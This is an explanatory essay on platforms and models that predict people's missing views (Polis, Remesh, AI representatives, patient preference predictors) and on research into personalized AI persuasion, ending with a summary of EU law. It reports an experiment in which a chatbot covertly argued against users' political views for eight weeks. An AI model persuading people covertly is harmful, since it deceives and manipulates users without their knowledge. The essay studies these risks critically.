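Polis is an open-source consultation tool that Taiwan used when it was deciding how to regulate Uber. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). If a participant hasn't seen a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average of other people's votes on it. For example, if six of ten voters agree with a statement, two disagree and two pass, the average is 0.4, so everyone else gets 0.4.

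Filling in a missing vote with the statement's average is a cautious form of imputation, because the value doesn't depend on anything about the person. Polis uses the completed table to map opinion along the two directions in which votes vary most. It first subtracts each statement's average, which turns every filled-in vote into zero. Someone who has voted on only a few statements would therefore land near the middle of the map and look like a moderate.

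To counter this, Polis leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes and moves the others outward by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. Emil, having voted on 25 of 100 statements, ends up twice as far from the center. This amounts to assuming that his other votes would partly continue the same pattern. Small and colleagues warn that the correction may be too strong early on, because Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements first.

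Polis then divides people into two to five opinion groups by their position on the map and looks for statements that all the groups support. It estimates each group's support from the real votes, as (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes), and multiplies the estimates together. A statement with 75% support in each of two groups scores 0.56, while one with 100% and 50% scores 0.50. If nobody in a group has voted on a statement, the formula estimates that group's support at 50%.

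The Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, says in *Sparse Matrix* that missing votes don't stop its algorithms from finding patterns. That is probably true for large groups, but a minority too small or scattered to form one of the five groups has no separate influence on what counts as common ground.

### Elicitation inference

Remesh, a commercial platform, goes further and predicts how each participant would vote on each statement. Its developers call this elicitation inference. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, introduced a version called STUMP, which combines a factor model with a language model. In the form that Lequeu and colleagues tested, it is

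P(agree) = sigmoid(person's scores · W e)

Here e is the list of numbers that a language model produces from the statement's wording, and W is a table of weights that condenses e into loadings. STUMP fits W and the person's scores to the votes. Because the loadings come from the wording, STUMP can predict votes on a statement that a participant has just written, much as Kim and Lee's model could predict answers to unasked survey questions.

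Konya and colleagues judge such systems partly by data efficiency, the number of views the system estimates per vote collected. With 1,000 people, 1,000 statements and ten votes per person, the system estimates a million views from 10,000 votes, an efficiency of 100. If the numbers of people and statements both double and each person still casts ten votes, it estimates four million views from 20,000 votes, an efficiency of 200. Konya and colleagues found that the number of votes needed per person did stay constant as consultations grew. But efficiency is little indication of how many estimates are correct.

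*Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Varga and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier Remesh model, without the language model, on held-out votes. The 111 participants, recruited online, answered open questions, voted on each other's responses and chose between pairs of them. With about 15 votes or choices per response, the model predicted the remaining agreement votes with 70–80% accuracy, and more data barely helped. The paper gives no baseline for always guessing the most common answer, so the popularity of the responses could account for much of this accuracy.

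Lequeu and colleagues tested STUMP and several other methods on 14 consultations. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of agreements and the share of disagreements predicted correctly, so always guessing "agree" scores only 50%. STUMP scored slightly below the best method, a neural network that represents votes as links between people and statements. Konya and colleagues had found that ordinary accuracy stopped improving after five votes per person. But balanced accuracy kept rising with more votes in the three consultations where Lequeu and colleagues checked, probably because ordinary accuracy depends mostly on popular answers, which a model can learn from other people's votes.

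### How sixty percent becomes unanimity

Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 agree with a statement, and a model has no information that separates them from the other 40. The model correctly gives each person a 60% chance of agreeing. If all 100 votes are missing, the final tally depends on how the platform fills them in.

| Method | Reported support | Votes filled in correctly | Dissenters recorded as dissenting |
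|---|---|---|---|
| Use the likeliest answer | 100% | 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Draw at random, with a 60% chance of "agree" | about 60% | about 52 | about 16 of 40 |
| Keep the probability of 0.6 | 60% | no individual votes | no individual votes |

Filling in the most likely answer is the best guess for each person, but it makes the group unanimous. Drawing answers at random from the predicted probabilities restores the share of supporters but gets fewer individuals right. It also records about 24 supporters as opponents, so most of the people listed as opponents actually agree. Keeping the probabilities gives the right total without assigning anyone a vote, which is enough if the platform only needs a total.

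Totals can also hide a minority. Suppose the same 40 of 100 people reject two statements, and the platform draws each vote separately. Support for each statement is still about 60%, but only about 16 people seem to reject both, and about 48 seem to reject only one. Drawing each person's two votes jointly would avoid this, but only if the model has learned that people who reject one statement tend to reject the other.

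A model can also assume that views are more closely linked than they are. If Ben is conservative on everything except cannabis, a model that relies on a left–right score will probably fill in a conservative vote for him on cannabis. Once it has done the same for everyone like Ben, the results no longer show the kind of cross-party alliance that many consultations are meant to find. The loss could be large, because Lauderdale and colleagues' single factor left much stable opinion unexplained.

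Relying on a single factor can also narrow what counts as agreement across divides, even when no one fills in missing votes. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, shows a correction to a post only if users with different perspectives endorse it. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), Community Notes measures perspective with one factor, fitted to users' ratings, that captures whatever divides users most. Two users who are close on that factor count as similar even if they disagree sharply about something else.

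Lequeu and colleagues checked for distortion in real consultations. For each statement, they calculated from the real votes a 95% confidence interval for support, then checked whether support in the completed table fell inside it. If eight of ten voters agree, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, and filling in "agree" for everyone else would push support above it. No method kept 95% of statements within their intervals in any consultation. More accurate methods were hardly better at this, and differences in balanced accuracy explained only 5% of the variation.

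Their completed tables contain only yes and no votes, so some of the distortion probably comes from rounding, as in the example of the 100 people. Better predictions wouldn't necessarily fix that, but adding up probabilities might. Bilich and colleagues calculated support that way.

Lequeu and colleagues also measured the error in estimated support within demographic groups, using the group with the largest error for each statement. Even the best method was off by an average of 21.7 percentage points. This figure is harder to interpret because two of the three consultations with demographic data had only about six votes per statement across all groups. Unless the statements in the analysis had many more votes than that, chance could produce large errors in small groups.

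### AI representatives for a named person

Some researchers want to go beyond filling in missing views and give each citizen an AI agent that takes part on their behalf. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) discusses one such proposal, "augmented democracy", in which people would personalize their agents and could let them vote.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to stand in for people at one step of a discussion. They used data from 2,290 participants in Britain, who met online in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The trained models read the opinions of people who weren't in the training data and wrote the criticism on their behalf.

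Agreement with the final statement, as predicted by another model, hardly fell when the models replaced one person's criticism or everyone's. No participant said whether the criticism written for them represented their views. Jarrett and colleagues define a good representative as one that leads to equally good outcomes for the group, even if it doesn't write what the person would have written.

That definition is weak when the person disagrees with everyone else. The mediator tended to ignore unusual criticism, so a representative could omit a lone objection that the mediator would have ignored anyway and still meet the definition. When a model replaced only one person's criticism, a second model's comparison of the final statements showed little difference between trained and untrained stand-ins, although untrained ones did lower predicted agreement. In one case, a participant supported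 a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model included this worry, while the smaller one only approved of the draft. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulating discussions, not for replacing the people in them.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, where agents can take part in discussions for absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, then writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements. When someone adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents move it, much as Polis fills in a missing vote with an average.

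Agents wrote more similar opinions on their own than after interviewing the user about the topic. The average similarity between two opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, where 1 means identical in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about the user didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference does fit the low variation among simulated respondents in the Twin-2K-500 panel.

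Low and colleagues didn't measure whether users agreed with their agents. Users can correct an opinion at any time, but of the 91 who had submitted one through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 ever made a correction. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have looked at it.

Even a perfect model of someone's views would leave open how an agent should act on them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) has a language model predict yes-or-no votes on policies from a voter's biography. Depending on the prompt, the model acts either as a delegate, who follows the voter's wishes, or as a trustee, who looks to the voter's long-term interests. For some voters, the predicted vote changes with the prompt. Someone who lets an agent vote for them would need to know which role it is taking.

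### Patients who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, somebody else has to decide about treatment. Patients can leave instructions in an advance directive, but most people never write one. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that directives also often fail to cover the situation that arises.

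In many countries, relatives are then supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the standard's factual question of what the patient would have decided from its moral claim that this is the right thing to do. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

The same paper cites a systematic review in which relatives got the patient's wishes wrong in roughly a third of cases. As with survey predictions, interpreting that figure requires knowing how often guessing the most common wish would be right and how consistent patients' own answers are.

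In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an alternative called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, religion and education. Rid and Wendler expected it to predict an average person's wishes at least as accurately as relatives do.

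The unanimity problem is more serious here. Suppose 60% of patients with the same recorded characteristics would refuse a ventilator. A hospital that always followed the most likely prediction would withhold it from all of them, including the 40% who would want it. Keeping the probability helps a consultation report the right total, but a hospital must either put Ana on a ventilator or not. It could still tell her family that the prediction is only slightly better than a coin toss.

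Critics also object to the kind of evidence the predictor uses. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the concern that a decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or income. To address this concern, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called P4, which would be a language model trained further on material from the individual patient, such as their social media posts.

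P4 is still a proposal. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, its proposers' 2026 reply to critics, describes what P4 would do "if realized" and argues that the objections are reasons to develop it carefully rather than abandon it.

The nearest evidence, from simulated survey respondents, suggests that general personal data may not help much. Models did best when the new question was close to one the person had already answered. A single conversation about a dying parent could therefore reveal more about someone's views on ventilators than years of posts about football and family holidays. Researchers could test P4 on people who can still state their treatment wishes, by hiding those wishes and comparing its predictions with those of relatives, a demographic model and the most common answer. Asking the same people again some months later would show how stable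 their wishes were.

### Speaking for someone who hasn't spoken

Even an accurate prediction is not a judgment the person has made. Voting is a way of taking part, and someone who skips a statement may have wanted to think about it or stay out of it. Lequeu and colleagues accept a version of this objection and write that inference can only complement real participation. Consent also varies between these uses. Habermolt's users choose to have an agent, while participants who vote on a few statements may not know that a platform will predict their other votes. A patient could authorize a predictor in advance, which would be quicker than writing instructions for every possible illness.

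The best reply to objections against predicting missing views is that leaving them out has consequences too. If a consultation counts only real votes, its results depend on who happened to see each statement. In a hospital, someone will make the decision with or without a prediction, and without one they often have only a distressed relative's guess to go on.

A prediction could add to a relative's guess without replacing it. Suppose a relative is right two-thirds of the time about whether a patient would accept a treatment, a predictor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 57% of cases, and will be right in 82% of those. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only 54% of the time, so the family would have good reason to look for more evidence. In practice, the two would probably make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement would be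 weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

Errors are harder to defend when they affect some groups more than others. If predictions counted as votes, the gaps in accuracy between groups on the General Social Survey would become gaps in representation. Equal accuracy isn't enough to prevent misrepresentation. Lequeu and colleagues give an example in which one group supports the first of two proposals and opposes the second, while another group does the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups is equally wrong about everyone, and its predictions show no disagreement between the groups. Relying on relatives is also unfair, because some patients have nobody who knows them well.

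Past answers can also misrepresent people whose views have since changed. P4 is meant to reflect what patients valued when they last had the capacity to decide, but much of its material could be far older. Chloe might have written at 25 that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable, but be living happily in one at 60. Giving recent material more weight would help, but Rehren found that most changes in people's moral judgments were temporary, so a system that discarded old answers too quickly would lose useful evidence. On Habermolt, correcting the agent's notes changes only its future contributions, and mistaken opinions remain in earlier discussions until the user finds them.

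Consultations can show people the predictions and replace them with real answers, which hospitals mostly can't do. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. They developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle topics such as medical advice, using elicitation inference to find statements with support across demographic groups. They turned those statements into draft policies and revised them with experts and members of the public. A new, larger sample then voted directly on the finished policies. Support was between 75% and 81%, and at least 70% in every demographic group they examined. This vote measures support for the policies that the predictions helped to select, but it can't recover a popular idea that the predictions ranked too low, so it would be worth asking people directly about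 some of the rejected statements as well.

A patient who can't speak can't contest a prediction, so the family would have to do it, and they would need to see the evidence behind it. If the patient recovers, doctors can ask what they would have wanted. The answer would come too late for the decision, but researchers could compare it with the prediction.

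## Using predicted values to persuade

A campaign may know that Ben and Dev both support the death penalty without knowing which argument would change either one's mind. In this invented example, a model gives each of them an 80% chance of supporting it, and the campaign can send one of two arguments against the death penalty. The last two columns show how much each argument would lower that chance.

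| | Predicted support | Argument about wrongful convictions | Argument about cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 80% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Dev | 80% | 2 points | 8 points |

If half of all supporters are like Ben and half are like Dev, sending everyone the argument about wrongful convictions lowers support by 6 points on average. Sending each person the argument that works better on them lowers it by 9. A campaign can't use the predicted views to get the extra 3 points, because they are the same for both people. If it guessed at random who was like Ben, it would lower support by only 5.5 points, less than if it sent everyone the wrongful convictions argument. It would have to guess right more than 57% of the time for tailoring to work better.

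The gain from tailoring is the average effect when everyone gets the message predicted to work best for them, minus the average effect when everyone gets the single best message. It is zero if the same message is best for everyone, even if some people respond far more than others. If the first argument moved Ben by 10 points and Dev by 3, and the second moved Ben by 8 and Dev by 2, the campaign would have a reason to contact Ben first but no reason to send them different arguments.

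Predictions of how people will respond to an argument are also harder to check than predictions of their views. Researchers can check a predicted view by hiding Ben's answer and comparing it with the prediction. But the effect of an argument is the difference between Ben's view after reading it and the view Ben would otherwise have had, and researchers can observe only one of these. They therefore have to assign messages at random and compare groups. A high score on held-out judgments is no evidence that a model can predict these effects.

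### Messages matched to personality or moral values

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In one, ChatGPT wrote five speeches for climate action, each appealing to a different moral value, and 192 people divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found each one. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech. The effect was not significant for care or purity.

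In a later study, 320 people each read one speech, based on either fairness or loyalty. They rated it as more effective when it matched their political ideology, but the match had no significant effect on how much they said they would donate. These outcomes don't show that anyone's view of climate policy changed, because someone who already supports climate action can rate the fairness speech highly without being persuaded.

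The same problem affects *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon et al., 2024), which found small benefits from matching political ads to personality. It estimated that better matching would lead an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000 to rate an ad above the midpoint of a scale of perceived persuasiveness. The paper counts these people as persuaded, but the figure can't be read as a number of votes.

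*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* tested arguments about the two main candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. Its two studies gave some support to matching arguments to liberals' or conservatives' moral values. Tailoring depends on the two groups responding differently, but in the second study the test for this difference was not significant for two of the three outcomes and only marginal for the third.

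### Tailored messages against strong general ones

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with both a strong untailored message and messages tailored to the wrong person. The experiment had 8,587 participants. GPT-4 wrote the messages, using up to nine demographic and political facts about the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

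| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong facts | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored and untailored messages did not differ significantly. On NATO, messages tailored with correct facts worked much better than those tailored with wrong ones, but the untailored message worked better than both. Without the untailored message for comparison, personalization would have appeared to help. Using more facts didn't significantly help either.

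Hackenburg and Margetts suggest two possible explanations for their result. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it, or GPT-4 may have misjudged or stereotyped its readers. The second is plausible given how much simulated respondents in the Twin-2K-500 panel exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result doesn't rule out benefits from other models or methods.

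Other experiments on written messages have also found little or no gain from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about schools. Its messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did not clearly beat a generic one. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. An earlier study by Ben Tappin and colleagues found that targeting helped on some issues, but according to MIT Sloan, targeting by several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting by one.

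In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals personalized to the wrong reader did worse than generic ones in both, so bad predictions can cost a fundraiser money.

The best-known result in favor of personalization comes from a debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned 900 people to argue one side of a question against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no such information. Without them, the increase was 22% and not statistically significant.

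The 81% combines the effect of personalization with any general advantage GPT-4 had over people. The effect of personalization alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as significant, but their *Author Correction* (2026) replaced this with a 49% increase in the odds (95% confidence interval −3% to +128%). The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit from personalization or with none.

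*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise estimate from a much larger experiment, in which 19 language models talked with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The experiment tested three ways of personalizing the conversations. The simplest gave the model the person's current view and their written explanation of it. The others also used demographic and political facts about the person to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

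Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence was 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic instruction to be persuasive, raising the effect from about 8.3 to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, was less persuasive than the basic instruction.

These models had people's actual views and reasons, which should be more useful than predicted ones, so more accurate predictions would probably add little to persuasion by these methods. Adapting to people could still matter despite the small gain from tailoring, because even an untailored chatbot could respond to what they said during the conversation.

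### Strong arguments without tailoring

The newest studies show that AI can be very persuasive without using predictions about individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political questions, AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. Measured against a control group, it also raised more than three times as much for charity as canvassers did.

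AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human speed and length, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The experiment compared AI with people, so it doesn't measure how much personalization adds. But one of Hackenburg and colleagues' explanations suggests why tailoring might add so little. A listener who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one that works on them. If a chatbot gives both arguments about the death penalty to Ben and to Dev, it doesn't have to predict which of them worries about cost.

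The effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Campaigns can also find strong general messages by testing them. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Language models are now another source of such messages. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

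A chatbot that persuades people in an experiment may not influence them much in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

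The covert chatbot needed to know each person's view to choose which side to argue, and a predicted view could have been used instead. But the study didn't compare tailored arguments with general ones, so it can't show what personalization added. It also doesn't show that openness makes arguments more persuasive, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, while the open conversation was devoted to persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

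### Harms that need little accuracy

Predicted views can do harm even when they don't make arguments more persuasive, because they can be used to sort people, which requires only a rough ranking. Suppose the public is evenly split on an issue and predictions correlate 0.3 with people's leanings, about what a one-factor model could achieve from twelve other answers. Among the tenth of people with the highest predicted support, about 71% would be supporters. A campaign could use that list to avoid many wasted calls, but an employer who used it to reject applicants would be wrong about the views of roughly three in ten of them.

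Parties already sort voters with simple data. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes a Dutch foundation, hired by more than 70 political parties, that combined polls with other data, such as municipal records, to locate likely supporters. A party may never contact the people it sorts into the wrong group, even if they would have been open to its case.

Exposing a person's predicted view can be dangerous whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose 5% of people hold a view that could cost them their jobs, and a model identifies 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Only about 30% of the people it flags hold the view. The model's overall accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% from predicting that nobody holds the view. Somebody could still publish a list of the people it flags, and those wrongly flagged would have trouble proving that they don't hold the view.

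A campaign or chatbot could also tell people what they already believe, which only requires predicting which side they are on. The evidence that this hardens opinions is weak. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that people's views did not grow stronger when AI tried to reinforce them, and that conversations overall made people less confident. But agreement might win trust without changing anyone's opinion. The people in Matz and colleagues' study preferred speeches that fit their values, and a candidate could exploit this by privately making incompatible promises to Ana and Ben.

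### What EU law covers

European Union law restricts some of these uses. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organizations from processing data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to information that organizations could infer. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the protection applies even if the information is wrong. The law could therefore easily cover a prediction about someone's view of abortion. Whether it covers a prediction about who they think should get a kidney is less clear, because not every moral judgment reveals a philosophical belief.

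A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to that use. They may not use profiling based on political opinions or other specially protected data. These rules would prohibit most targeting based on predicted political views.

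Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would not normally cover an openly persuasive chatbot that gives accurate facts. A covert one might count as manipulative or deceptive, but significant harm would be hard to show if its effect were as small as the 1 point that Velez and colleagues measured.

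The advertising regulation also requires labels that identify political ads and disclose targeting, but these may not protect people much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on ads matched to personality, and the matched ads kept their persuasive advantage. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them looks more promising. It reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), while a plain label had little effect.
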